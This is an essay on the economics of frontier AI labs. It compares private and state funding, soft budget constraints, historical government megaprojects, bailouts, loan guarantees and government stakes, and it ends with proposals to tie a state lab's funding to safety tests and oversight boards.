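A crash would probably slow scaling for a time, but it could also make compute cheaper for anyone who still had money. It might therefore slow the weaker labs while helping the strongest one scale faster. If neoclouds went bankrupt and sold their chips at half price, a company like Google could buy twice as many for the same money. In the compute-pricing model, this is the same as a subsidy, which could make a disaster more likely unless it drove every rival out of the race.

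A crash could also shrink funding for safety research. Labs would have less to spend, and donors who own AI shares would have less to give. Mowshowitz mentions that Anthropic recently contributed 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and whatever the fund spends on safety will depend on the share price. Anyone who hopes a crash will give safety research more time should therefore want some of that research funded from other sources, ideally with cash set aside beforehand.

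## How much a government would spend, and whether it would stop

The brake argument also holds only if a state lab faces a weaker limit on spending than a private one. That depends on how much money a government would provide, how quickly officials would approve new work, and whether they would stop funding work that went badly. Past government spending on atomic bombs, Moon landings, missiles and particle accelerators gives some evidence on all three.

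### The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the hyperscalers

The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of US GDP in its most expensive year, and NASA spent about 0.8 percent at the height of the Apollo programme. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated that the same shares of today's economy would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

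Adjusting only for inflation gives much smaller sums. NASA's largest budget of the period, $5.9 billion in 1966, would be about $60 billion at today's prices, and the whole Manhattan Project about $40 billion. Shares of GDP are probably the better guide to what a determined government might spend, because a richer country can afford a larger project.

Private companies already spend more than either. The five big hyperscalers plan to invest $800 billion or more in 2026, about 2.6 percent of GDP. Some of this will pay for ordinary cloud services or sites abroad, but even half of it would exceed NASA's peak share of GDP.

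Congress would struggle to match such sums. The Pentagon asked for $168 billion for procurement in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes, which will cost about $2.4 trillion to develop and buy over decades. The five hyperscalers are investing nearly as much in the three years from 2025 to 2027.

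A state lab would not have to outspend the whole industry, though. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of about $22 billion a year. A state lab funded at NASA's peak share of GDP would have 11 times as much. That advantage would shrink as Anthropic's contracts for new capacity began, but would stay large for a few years.

The comparison also depends on how confident investors are. In a boom like that of 2026, a government might well spend less on AI than private companies do. In a bust it could easily spend more, which is when Schneier and Sanders want it to take over the labs. A state lab would then keep scaling when a private lab would have had to slow down. The limit investors impose matters most when they lose confidence, so a government could weaken it considerably without ever matching boom-year spending.

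### What the Epoch estimate assumed

Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out by the end of 2027 if it treated AI like the Apollo program. They assumed that the government would spend $244 billion a year for three years, 80 percent of it on chips, and that each dollar would buy 30 percent more computing power every year. If the project ran all its chips for 100 days at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, it would perform about 1.2 × 10^29 calculations.

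They checked this by adding up the chips that American companies were likely to own by then. The total was equivalent to about 27 million Nvidia H100s, which could perform about 3 × 10^29 calculations in the same time. Their headline figure, 2 × 10^29, lies between this and the earlier estimate. It is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and would be reached about two years earlier than the existing trend implies.

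The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 could supply this if the government used the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first.

The estimate dates from July 2025, when Berg and Ho expected US spending on AI hardware to average about $230 billion a year. That figure soon looked low. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a typical AI campus, so the five companies' investment in 2026 would include about $550 billion of such equipment. If only half of that were for AI in the United States, it would still exceed the projection. An Apollo-sized budget would therefore be a smaller increase relative to current spending than it seemed in 2025.

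Their warnings have held up better. They pointed out that a lab has to run a series of smaller experiments before a very large training run, and that money can do little to shorten that process. OpenAI's long trouble with pretraining, despite enormous investment, is consistent with this. They also assumed ample political support, which is harder to take for granted given the local opposition to data centres.

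### Faster scaling without more money

A government that merged the leading labs could train larger models without spending more. Forethought expects that, all else equal, combining all Western compute in one project would speed up AGI development. Suppose four labs each train a similar model on a million chips. A merged lab could train one model on all four million.

Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and move scaling forward by about a year, half of the two-year acceleration in their headline estimate. This gain would happen only once, since the government could not merge the same labs again.

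More compute would also speed up research. Under the equation Tadepalli uses, a lab with 4.5 times the research compute and the same labour would improve its methods about twice as fast. The real gain would probably be smaller, because discoveries already spread between labs and some of the merged lab's chips would have to keep serving customers.

This acceleration would come from the merger rather than from public money, so it would also happen if regulators let OpenAI, Anthropic and Google merge their AI work under private ownership. A new national lab that left the private companies running would not get this speedup and would have to buy its own chips.

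A sceptic can reply that capital markets already provide more money than a state would, and that the best of several competing labs would probably be better run than a single merged lab. Progress depends on many small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and when to give up on an idea. If a merged lab had 4.5 times the compute but got half as much from each chip, its advantage would fall to 2.25 times. If it got a fifth as much, it would be slower than the labs it replaced. No one has good evidence on which outcome is more likely.

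### Why a soft budget can slow a lab down

A government that cannot stop bad projects has a reason to approve new ones slowly. Qian and Xu (1998) model this in *Innovation and bureaucracy under soft and hard budget constraints*. Their model, which Maskin and Xu summarise, extends the refinancing problem described earlier to projects whose cost nobody knows at the start, not even the people who propose them.

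In a hypothetical set of ten projects, each needs $1 billion for research and then $4 billion for development, and the finished product is worth $8 billion on average. Six need nothing more and make $3 billion each. The other four turn out to need a further $5 billion each, so they lose $2 billion each if finished. The innovators learn which kind they have at the end of the research stage, before anyone else does.

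With many investors, an innovator who discovers that a project is expensive expects no rescue and gives up after the research stage, losing only $1 billion. With a single government funder, the innovator continues. By the time officials learn of the problem, they have spent $5 billion. Another $5 billion will get them something worth $8 billion, so they pay.

The government can protect itself by consulting experts and holding committee meetings before it approves a project. Suppose this costs $0.6 billion per project, mostly because of the delay. The experts identify all four expensive projects if they understand the field, but only two if the field is new.

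| Total gain from ten projects | Well-understood field | New field |
|---|---|---|
| Many investors, no screening | $14 billion | $14 billion |
| One government, no screening | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| One government, with screening | $12 billion | $8 billion |

In the well-understood field, screening is worth its cost to the government, which ends up only $2 billion behind the investors. In the new field, screening makes the result worse, so the government's best option is to fund everything, which leaves it $4 billion behind. The investors do not need to screen in either field, because bad projects stop early without it. The example understates the government's disadvantage, since experts who do not understand a field will also reject some good projects.

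### Soviet rockets and Soviet computers

Maskin and Xu see this pattern in the Soviet Union, which screened research projects intensively. It did well in aerospace, where engineers understood the relevant physics from the start, but badly in computers, where the science was still at an early stage when development began. The model predicts that centralised economies will lag furthest behind in technologies that rely on recent scientific advances.

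Two industries are thin evidence for a theory. *Innovation in centralized organizations* (Chulkov, 2014) instead attributes the Soviet record to the number of people who had to approve an idea. A hierarchy requires approval at every level, while in a decentralised system one supporter may be enough. Suppose each reviewer independently accepts 80 percent of good ideas and 30 percent of bad ones. If two reviewers must both agree, 64 percent of good ideas and 9 percent of bad ones get through. If either can approve an idea alone, 96 percent of good ideas and 51 percent of bad ones get through.

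If Qian and Xu are right, a government that could commit to stopping bad projects could also relax its screening. On Chulkov's account, a state lab with a perfectly hard budget would still miss good ideas unless researchers could take them elsewhere. Guo's research on drug companies is consistent with either view. Companies with more research alliances with small independent firms invented more new kinds of drugs, although this may be partly because better companies attract more partners.

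Building a larger version of an existing frontier AI model is somewhat like Soviet aerospace, because researchers can predict fairly well how pretraining loss will fall as compute grows. Finding new training methods is more like early Soviet computing, since most ideas fail and experts cannot reliably tell in advance which will work. A state lab might therefore be good at scaling but poor at improving its methods.

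A lab like that would not necessarily advance faster than a private one. In the earlier example, the private lab's spending grew 2.5 times a year and its methods improved threefold. A state lab whose methods improved only 1.9 times a year would have to quadruple its spending every year to keep up. After three years it would be spending 64 times as much as at the start, compared with about 16 times for the private lab.

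The Manhattan Project does not fit this theory well. It had one funder and the physics was only a few years old, yet it produced a bomb in about three years. Its leaders pursued several ways of making bomb material and more than one bomb design at once, before they knew which would work. They dropped some that disappointed them, including the gas centrifuge in 1942 and a gun-type plutonium bomb in 1944. They could move the money to alternatives, which in Berglöf and Roland's model makes a funder more willing to stop a project. A government that believed it was in a race might run an AI lab the same way, with little screening and much duplication.

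The Soviet Union could also stop a failing project. Harrison's *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure* examines the Soviet attempt to power aircraft with steam turbines between 1932 and 1939. Budgets for individual projects were often loose once the state had sunk money into them, but officials tightened them from time to time.

### The Pentagon's rule for overruns

The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 is meant to stop US weapon programmes that cost too much. It requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when the cost per unit of a major weapon rises too far above its baseline, the official estimate. A significant breach is a rise of 15 percent over the current baseline or 30 percent over the original one. A critical breach is a rise of 25 percent over the current baseline or 50 percent over the original. After a critical breach, the Pentagon has 60 days to either end the programme or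 certify that it is essential to national security and explain what went wrong. Since 2009 the default has been to end the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*.

On paper this is a hard budget constraint, but the Pentagon found ways to soften it. It could once avoid a breach by adopting a new, higher baseline. Congress closed this loophole in 2006 by adding the comparison with the original baseline, which put 11 more programmes in breach. The same law also let 25 programmes raise their original baselines.

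The Department of Defense's *Updates to Selected Analyses from the Performance of the Defense Acquisition System* covers 202 major programmes between 1997 and 2017. Of these, 61 had a breach, and 42 had a critical one. Its notes show that the Pentagon terminated only four programmes after a breach instead of certifying them. A contractor looking at this record would expect a chance of rescue well above one in three, the level above which a bad project was worth starting in the earlier refinancing example.

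But the Pentagon stops programmes more often than the count of four suggests, though usually late and seldom through the procedure that Congress designed for it. Another nine breaches happened because officials had already decided to end the programme, which left fewer units to share the development costs. Three of these programmes, including an amphibious vehicle for the Marines, had continued for four to six years after an earlier critical breach. The list also leaves out any programme that officials cancelled before its costs had risen far enough to report.

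Recent cases look similar. GAO describes three programmes that the Pentagon had ended or was about to end in 2026, after five, seven and 13 years of development. The oldest, a control system for GPS satellites, had a critical cost breach in 2016 and eventually cost more than $7 billion. The Navy cut another, the Constellation frigate, from 20 ships to two. It then planned to spend $2 billion on finding other work for the shipyard and on training and retaining workers.

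Ending a project may not reduce spending. The Army gave up on an augmented-reality headset for soldiers after seven years, leaving almost 10,000 finished units in storage. It moved the money to a new headset programme and the contract to a different company. A state lab might likewise abandon a failed model and start a larger one with the same budget.

The law may still do some good. The Congressional Research Service reports that breaches averaged about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997, but 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. Programmes may have become better at controlling costs, or their managers may have learned to start with higher estimates. The second explanation fits GAO's latest figures better. Of 72 major programmes with cost data, 46 became more expensive over the past year, by $122 billion in total, while 16 became cheaper, by $47 billion in total.

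### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is a nuclear missile that Northrop Grumman is developing to replace the Minuteman III, which is about 50 years old. The programme was supposed to cost $77.7 billion, but the total was heading for about $160 billion when the Pentagon declared a critical cost breach in January 2024. Both figures are from Losey (2026), *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*. Most of the overrun came from the silos and launch centres, with little from the missile itself.

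In July 2024 the Pentagon decided that the Sentinel missile programme was too important to national security to cancel. It withdrew its approval for full development and told the Air Force to restructure the programme and control its costs. The Air Force's new estimate was at least $141 billion, according to GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026). The $63 billion increase is nearly twice what OpenAI spent in 2025.

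Officials then found that many of the old silos were too worn to reuse, and in 2025 they decided to dig 450 new ones. In October 2026 the Air Force said it might have to buy land for 120 of them and began a new environmental review (Hadley 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). The first missiles were due to be ready in 2029 but are now expected in the early 2030s.

In February GAO expected Sentinel's first test flight in March 2028, but by September the Air Force was aiming for 2027 (Stassis 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*). New cost figures were not ready that month (Aviation Week, *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*). On 5 December Wolfe reported that the Pentagon was close to approving full development again (Wolfe 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification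 Near, Official Says*). By then the programme will have continued for almost three years after its breach.

The refinancing model explains only part of this. In January 2024 no Sentinel had flown and most of the spending lay ahead, so sunk costs were a weak reason to continue. Officials continued because they thought the country needed the missile at almost any price. They had an alternative of sorts, since GAO says the Air Force may have to keep Minuteman III running until 2050 anyway, 14 years longer than planned. But its parts are running short, and nobody wanted to rely on it indefinitely.

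### Two programmes that Congress and NASA cut

Congress can end a very large project, as it did with the Superconducting Super Collider. The collider was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, in an 87-kilometre ring-shaped tunnel under Texas. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993. Congress cancelled it that October, after the government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

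Congress refused to cover the collider's overrun, which was about a tenth the size of Sentinel's. The collider had no military use, and the Cold War, which had made scientific prestige seem urgent, was over. Physicists could hope to do much of the same research in Europe, where the Large Hadron Collider later found the Higgs boson. About half the states had wanted to host the collider, but most lost interest once the government chose Texas. The space station, which had contractors in many states and foreign partners that a cancellation would have offended, survived in the House of Representatives that summer by one vote.

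Apollo ended early even though it had done what Congress paid for. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. NASA had planned ten landings, but in 1970 it cancelled the last three, even though it had already built rockets for them. By then the United States had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, and the Vietnam War and domestic programs were competing for the money.

A state AI lab might lose its funding in the same way if it clearly won its race or a rival dropped out. But AI has no equivalent of the first Moon landing, so officials could always find a reason to pay for a more capable model.

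### What makes a public budget soft

These programmes suggest that a government is likely to keep paying when there is a security rationale, no good substitute, and many people who benefit from the spending.

| Programme | Security rationale | Substitute | Main beneficiaries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Nuclear deterrence | An ageing missile | Contractors and bases in several states | Continued despite a large overrun |
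| Constellation frigate | Naval strength | Other warships | Mainly one shipyard | Cut from 20 ships to two |
| Super Collider | Little after the Cold War | Accelerators elsewhere | Mainly Texas | Cancelled |
| Last Apollo landings | Weak once the race was won | Earlier landings had met the goal | Contractors in many states | Cancelled |

Four cases cannot show how much each condition matters. Apollo had many beneficiaries and still had its last planned landings cancelled, so their support is probably not enough without a pressing reason to continue. The frigate had a security rationale, but the Navy had substitutes and cut it. The watchdog group POGO notes that the F-35 fighter continued after a critical breach even though its cost nearly doubled. The services had planned around it for years and had no comparable aircraft to buy instead.

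A state AI lab would almost certainly have a security rationale. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that the US energy secretary was already calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The lab would probably also benefit many groups, including chip makers, power companies, builders and their shareholders. Residents who oppose data centres would resist the spending, but a government that thought the country's safety was at stake might overrule them.

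Whether the government had a substitute for its lab would depend on how it had created the lab. If it founded a new one and left the private companies running, officials could cancel it and buy models from Anthropic or Google, much as the Navy can buy other ships. If it merged the leading labs, cancelling the project would leave the country without a frontier lab. The brake argument therefore applies best to a merged lab, which would have the most compute and the budget that was hardest to cut.

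Officials ended the programmes described here because they cost too much, ran late, did not work or no longer seemed necessary. None of them was a working programme that officials gave up because it was too dangerous to outsiders, so even a hard public budget might not stop a dangerous AI model that was on time and that the military wanted.

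## Private labs with public backing, and state labs with fixed budgets

A state-owned lab has a fixed budget if the government refuses to cover its overruns, and a private lab has a soft one if a backer always covers them. Public ownership probably makes a soft budget more likely, but every combination of ownership and budget type exists.

| | Hard budget | Soft budget |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Neoclouds such as CoreWeave; OpenAI, if nobody would rescue it | Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group; large US airlines |
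| State | The Superconducting Super Collider | Hungarian state firms; the Sentinel missile |

Some of these placements are debatable, because nobody can be sure how hard a budget is until the organisation overspends. Google DeepMind has a soft budget only while Alphabet is willing to keep paying, and Alphabet could give it a fixed one next year. The Super Collider seemed to have a soft budget until its estimated cost had more than doubled and Congress cancelled it.

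The airlines belong on the soft side because they came to expect rescue. Congress rescued them in 2001 and again in 2020. In the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* (2026), Matthew Scherer points out that they had paid out 96 percent of their free cash flow to shareholders in the decade before the second rescue. Scherer thinks they saved so little because they correctly guessed that the government would rescue them again.

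### OpenAI and the word "backstop"

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested the US government could guarantee loans for AI infrastructure. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) put the cost of the company's planned expansion at more than $1 trillion. Friar thought a guarantee would make borrowing much cheaper, and the Californian broadcaster KION quoted her saying it would also increase "the amount of debt that you can take on top of an equity portion".

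Friar withdrew the remark the same night, writing that "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" (Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions (Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025)). He added that if OpenAI made mistakes it could not fix, "we should fail". He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories (techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout*).

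OpenAI still wanted other kinds of public help. Shortly before Altman's post, it had asked the government to let AI data centres qualify for manufacturing incentives, according to Tom's Hardware. Such an incentive need not soften a company's budget constraint, because the company gets the same amount whether its project succeeds or fails. A loan guarantee, by contrast, costs the government more the worse the project goes.

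David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the United States had at least five major frontier companies and "If one fails, others will take its place" (Dataconomy). That is a good reason to believe the promise if a single lab gets into trouble, but not if all five do. A few weeks later, Sacks warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and wrote, "We can't afford to go backwards."

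Companies that expect to fail together may take more risks. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Enrico Perotti in which banks tighten credit and firms that have not modernised keep selling to customers who cannot pay. Once enough firms are nearly insolvent, even some that could have reformed prefer to wait for a collective rescue. Nvidia's guarantees for data-centre developers in 2026 look a little like this, although Nvidia had an ordinary commercial reason to help its customers buy chips.

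The US government has abandoned a clear limit under pressure before. Federal insurance covers bank deposits up to $250,000. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, wealthy technology investors argued that the whole industry was at risk, and within a weekend regulators guaranteed every deposit. The Open Markets Institute puts the cost at about $20 billion. A letter the Senate Banking Committee posted online in November 2025 suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that it would have to be rescued.

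### More building under the same pressure

A federal loan guarantee could let a private lab scale much faster, though the lab would still need revenue. Suppose a developer has $4 billion of its own and wants to build data centres. Without the guarantee, lenders will cover 60 percent of the cost at 12 percent interest. With it, they would cover 90 percent at 5 percent.

| | Without a guarantee | With a guarantee |
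|---|---|---|
| Developer's own money | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Loans | $6 billion | $36 billion |
| Data centres it can build | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| Interest each year | $0.72 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Developer's loss if they turn out to be worth half their cost | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Lenders' loss in that case | $1 billion | none |
| Taxpayers' loss in that case | none | $16 billion |

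The guarantee lets the developer build four times as much and still lose no more than $4 billion. Lenders have little reason to ask whether anyone will use the data centres, because the government will repay them if the developer cannot. But the developer's interest bill is two and a half times as large, so it needs more revenue, and its shareholders still want profits.

A lab that built its own data centres this way, or rented them from such a developer, would be in the same position. It would still have a private lab's commercial reason to hurry its tests, which is the concern in the relief argument, but it would no longer face the financing limit that the brake argument relies on. A private lab with a public guarantee could therefore be more dangerous than either an ordinary private lab or a state lab with a secure, fixed budget.

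The government could prevent some of this by capping the total it guarantees. If it backed no more than $6 billion of loans in the example, the developer could build little more than before, though more cheaply. The government could also withdraw the guarantee from labs that failed safety tests. But that threat would be hard to carry out, since a lab that lost its guarantee might default and leave the government to repay the existing loans.

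### Shares for the government

By the summer of 2026 the discussion had moved from guarantees to shares. OpenAI proposed giving the US government up to 5 percent of the company to start a fund for the public. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company had been discussing the idea with White House officials for more than a year, and that the fund would rely on donated shares instead of taxpayers' money. OpenAI wanted other labs to give similar stakes. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that some OpenAI investors thought the offer was a publicity stunt, and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

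Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the top AI companies, paid in shares. President Trump preferred voluntary stakes and pointed to the government's stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel, whose shares had risen nearly 400 percent. David Sacks, the former AI czar, opposed government stakes and warned against nationalisation, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

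In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising the labs but was still undecided about taking shares in them: "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in the company.

A lab that donates a stake to the government receives no money for it, so the stake does not directly soften the lab's budget. It may do so indirectly by giving the government a reason to want the lab to grow, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes. The government would also profit from the release of a model it might otherwise hold back.

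The government's financial motive would be weak if its stake were small. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $62.5 billion. If delaying a model for a month reduced the company's value by 1 percent, the government would lose about $625 million, which is very little in the federal budget. If OpenAI needed $30 billion to survive but would be worth only $25 billion afterwards, private investors would refuse to pay. A government that paid would recover $1.25 billion through a 5 percent stake. With a 50 percent stake it would recover $12.5 billion, making a rescue much more attractive.

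The political motive for a rescue could be stronger, because OpenAI's shares might go into savings accounts for American households, and a bankruptcy would then cost millions of voters money. Lenders might also take a government stake as a sign that the lab would not be allowed to fail, and offer it cheaper loans without any formal guarantee. If the shares are meant only to spread the gains from AI, a tax on AI companies' profits could do much the same with less risk that lenders would expect a rescue.

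### Should a government rescue a failing lab?

Scherer argues that the usual reasons for a bailout do not apply to AI companies. Closing a large bank is dangerous because other banks, households and employers need the money it holds. An AI company holds little of other people's money, so a bankruptcy court can sell or restructure it while its data centres keep running. If its failure threatened a bank, the government could deal with the bank directly. Bailouts also tend to help the largest companies buy weaker ones, and they encourage everyone to take more risks in the future.

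Scherer's reply to the argument about China is less convincing. He argues that generative AI is too unreliable for important military work and too unprofitable to be worth saving. By late 2026, however, Anthropic's operations were producing cash and its models were doing a growing share of its research. A government might reasonably think that losing such a company would weaken the country. Congress rescued Lockheed, then the largest US defence contractor, for a similar reason in 1971. But the more useful a lab's technology is, the easier it should be to find a private buyer.

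Safety is another argument for public support. A lab close to bankruptcy may risk releasing a model before it finishes testing. Its security staff may leave just when spies are most interested in its models, and a court trying to repay creditors might sell the models to a careless buyer. Public money could keep the lab's security and safety teams working during a bankruptcy for far less than the cost of its next training run.

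A government can rescue a company without protecting its shareholders. In 2009 the US government supported General Motors and Chrysler through bankruptcy. The two companies received about $80 billion in total, but GM's old shareholders lost nearly everything. If a lab's shareholders expected the same treatment, they would have good reason to avoid overspending. Its lenders would be careful only if they also expected to lose money. Schneier and Sanders would not bail out investors in a failing lab, which would have a similar effect.

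Treating managers harshly in a rescue can lead them to hide losses. In a model by Philippe Aghion, Philippe Bolton and Steven Fries, also described by Maskin and Xu, bank managers who expect to lose their jobs in a rescue hide their losses by renewing bad loans, while those who expect to stay exaggerate how much money they need. A lab's chief executive might similarly hide a shortage of cash, and regulators would then learn too late that the lab had a reason to cut corners.

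### Several funders for a state lab

A state lab needs some other limit on its spending if no investor can refuse it money. The state could divide the lab's funding among several independent bodies. Haizhou Huang and Chenggang Xu have shown that this can make a refusal of further money credible even when the funders together could afford to continue.

In Huang and Xu's model, two funders have started a project that needs more money. They can finish it under plan A or plan B, and each funder has private information about which is better. But their interests conflict. The more strongly one funder's information points to plan A, the more that funder would gain from plan B, and the reverse holds for the other. Each therefore has a reason to mislead the other, and no arrangement in the model can both make them honest and always lead to the better plan.

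Suppose finishing the project costs another $10 billion. The right plan would return $14 billion and the wrong one $4 billion. A single funder with all the information would choose the right plan and pay for it. Two funders who cannot trust each other might have to choose by coin toss, which would return $9 billion on average. That is less than the cost of finishing, so they would do better to stop. Researchers who foresee this are less likely to propose a project that may run over budget.

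Congress could try to copy this by dividing a state lab's budget between, say, the Energy Department and the Pentagon, each with its own technical advisers and no duty to share what it learns. Two offices that report to the same person and read the same documents would not be enough. The president could easily undo the arrangement by ordering the agencies to cooperate, and Congress could undo it by giving one agency the whole budget. Dividing the funding between countries would be harder to undo, but foreign partners can also make a project harder to cancel, as they did with the space station.

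The method also creates safety risks. Funders who cannot agree on how to finish a project may also be unable to agree on how to repair a dangerous model. Klaus Schmidt has argued that a government may find it easier to refuse a state firm more money when it understands the firm less well. The same may be true of a state lab, but the government needs to understand the lab very well to judge whether its models are safe. The government could give detailed technical information to a safety regulator and only cost figures to the officials who set the budget.

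Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland propose a different way to divide funding. They compare a national government that pays for everything with local governments that raise and spend their own money. Local governments compete to attract businesses by building roads and power lines, so they give up more when they spend money on a bailout.

Suppose a region has $1 billion. Rescuing a loss-making state firm would be worth $1.2 billion. New power lines would be worth $1.1 billion to the country but $1.4 billion to the region, because they would attract factories from its neighbours. A national government would rescue the firm, while the region would build the power lines. The firm's managers know this, so they cut costs before they need a rescue. Qian and Xu have argued that limited local budgets hardened the constraints on some Chinese state firms in this way.

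This arrangement would be difficult to apply to a frontier lab because few regions could afford one. Regions also compete to host large projects, so a state government might spend its money on power lines for the lab itself. A national government could undo the arrangement by sending the region extra money, but it would have to pay for the grant and face complaints from other regions that wanted the same.

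### Ceilings that last several years

A simpler rule would give the lab a fixed sum for several years. Congress might provide $100 billion for five years and forbid any additions. The lab would not have to impress anyone before an annual budget vote, and it would know that no more money was coming.

A state lab with a fixed budget could still scale considerably. If it spent $20 billion each year and each dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before, it could buy nearly four times as much in the fifth year as in the first. Better training methods would increase capability further. A government that wanted a firmer limit on capability would have to cap training compute as well as the budget.

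The rule would also have to count long-term contracts. A state lab that signed computing contracts like Anthropic's could stay within this year's budget while forcing Congress to pay for many years. The lab might also spend most of its money early and then ask for more to finish a half-trained model. Holding back a reserve that the lab could spend only in the last two years would reduce this temptation.

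Congress could raise the ceiling by passing another spending law. That would require a majority and perhaps an embarrassing debate, but members who feared a Chinese lead might welcome voting for more. The Pentagon raises official cost estimates to avoid breaching the Nunn-McCurdy limits, which suggests that officials would also look for ways around this ceiling. This would be easier if the budget were secret, because fewer people would notice.

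### Money released after safety tests

Under another rule, the government would pay the lab in stages and release money for the next stage only after the lab had passed safety tests. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for such tests, but takes no position on whether a government should create such a project. It does not propose a budget ceiling or tie funding to the tests, though a government could add both to the design.

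Under her proposal, Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts that could stop the project from training a model at a new compute threshold. The board would also review each model after its first stage of training, before researchers used it inside the project, and whenever they wanted to give it more access to data or computer systems. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that going further would be acceptably safe. Continuing would require a supermajority of the board.

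Any worried member of the technical staff could request an immediate pause through a designated colleague, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt. A separate team would estimate the risk at each checkpoint, so that the people trying to finish the model would not also judge how dangerous it was.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that these rules could cause long delays, since nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for systems much more capable than today's. The rules could therefore limit scaling even if the project had all the money it needed. Unlike investors, the board would base its decision on danger rather than expected profit.

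If money depended on the tests, officials would be under more pressure to approve later stages. Suppose a finished model is worth $60 billion to the government. Design costs $5 billion, the main training run $25 billion and the remaining work $10 billion. If the board refuses to approve the main run, the government gives up a gain of $25 billion, because finishing the model would still cost $35 billion. If the board stops the project after the main run, the government gives up $50 billion, because finishing would cost only another $10 billion. Small tests before the main run are therefore valuable, even if some dangers appear only in the finished model.

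If passing a test releases $25 billion, the lab has a strong reason to choose an easy test. The board should therefore set the tests, and a failed test should pause the project without cutting the pay of the safety researchers who have to find a solution.

The president and the Senate could weaken the board by appointing members who were less worried about the risks. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modeling it on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the nuclear weapons plants and can have no more than three of its five members from one party. If a five-member board needed four votes to approve a training run, two members could block it, and the president would have to replace at least one of them. This could take years if their terms were long. Congress could abolish the board much faster, but only by passing a law. The nuclear board can only give advice, which the Energy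 Department may reject with little consequence, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AI board to have binding powers.

### A separate budget for safety

A fixed budget could make safety worse if the lab covered overruns by cutting safety work, as NASA cut the shuttle's budget to pay for the space station. Suppose a lab has $80 billion for building models and $20 billion for safety. If model-building runs $15 billion over and the director can move money freely, only $5 billion may be left for safety.

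Congress could put the safety money in a separate account and forbid transfers out of it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to put one safety project outside the main lab, probably in an Energy Department national laboratory. It would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI. Other countries could help, since this work would need less secrecy than building the models.

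The safety account could also grow in proportion to any extra money for the models, which would preserve its share of the total. With the budget above, every additional $4 billion for model-building would bring $1 billion for safety, so a $60 billion supplement would cost the government $75 billion. The added cost would slightly discourage the government from paying for overruns.

Congress could repeal such a rule, but the lab's director might get around it more easily by describing ordinary research as safety research. Making a model follow instructions better, for example, can make it both safer and more profitable. An outside auditor could object if someone other than the director chose the auditor and if the auditor could see what the money had bought.

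### Two vetoes

Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, private companies would develop AI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. Bostrom argues that this gives something like two vetoes, because a project would need the approval of both the company's leaders and its home government, whereas a Manhattan Project for AI would need only the government's approval. The model needs no large public budget, though governments may buy shares. Bostrom expects existing labs and investors to resist it less than they would nationalisation.

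One objection to the model is that investors may lose interest if the government bans profitable activities that harm other people. The companies might then need large public subsidies, and the model would lose some of its appeal to existing labs and investors. Bostrom replies that such bans are compatible with the model. He thinks it is hard to tell from general research on corruption whether company leaders are more trustworthy than the officials who would run a state project, and that the answer may depend on the particular people.

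Two vetoes stop more dangerous training runs if the people who hold them have different reasons for refusing. Suppose a government would stop half of all dangerous runs, and a company's leaders would stop 30 percent. If their decisions are unrelated, 35 percent of dangerous runs go ahead, compared with 50 percent under the government alone. If the company refuses only runs that the government would also have refused, 50 percent still go ahead.

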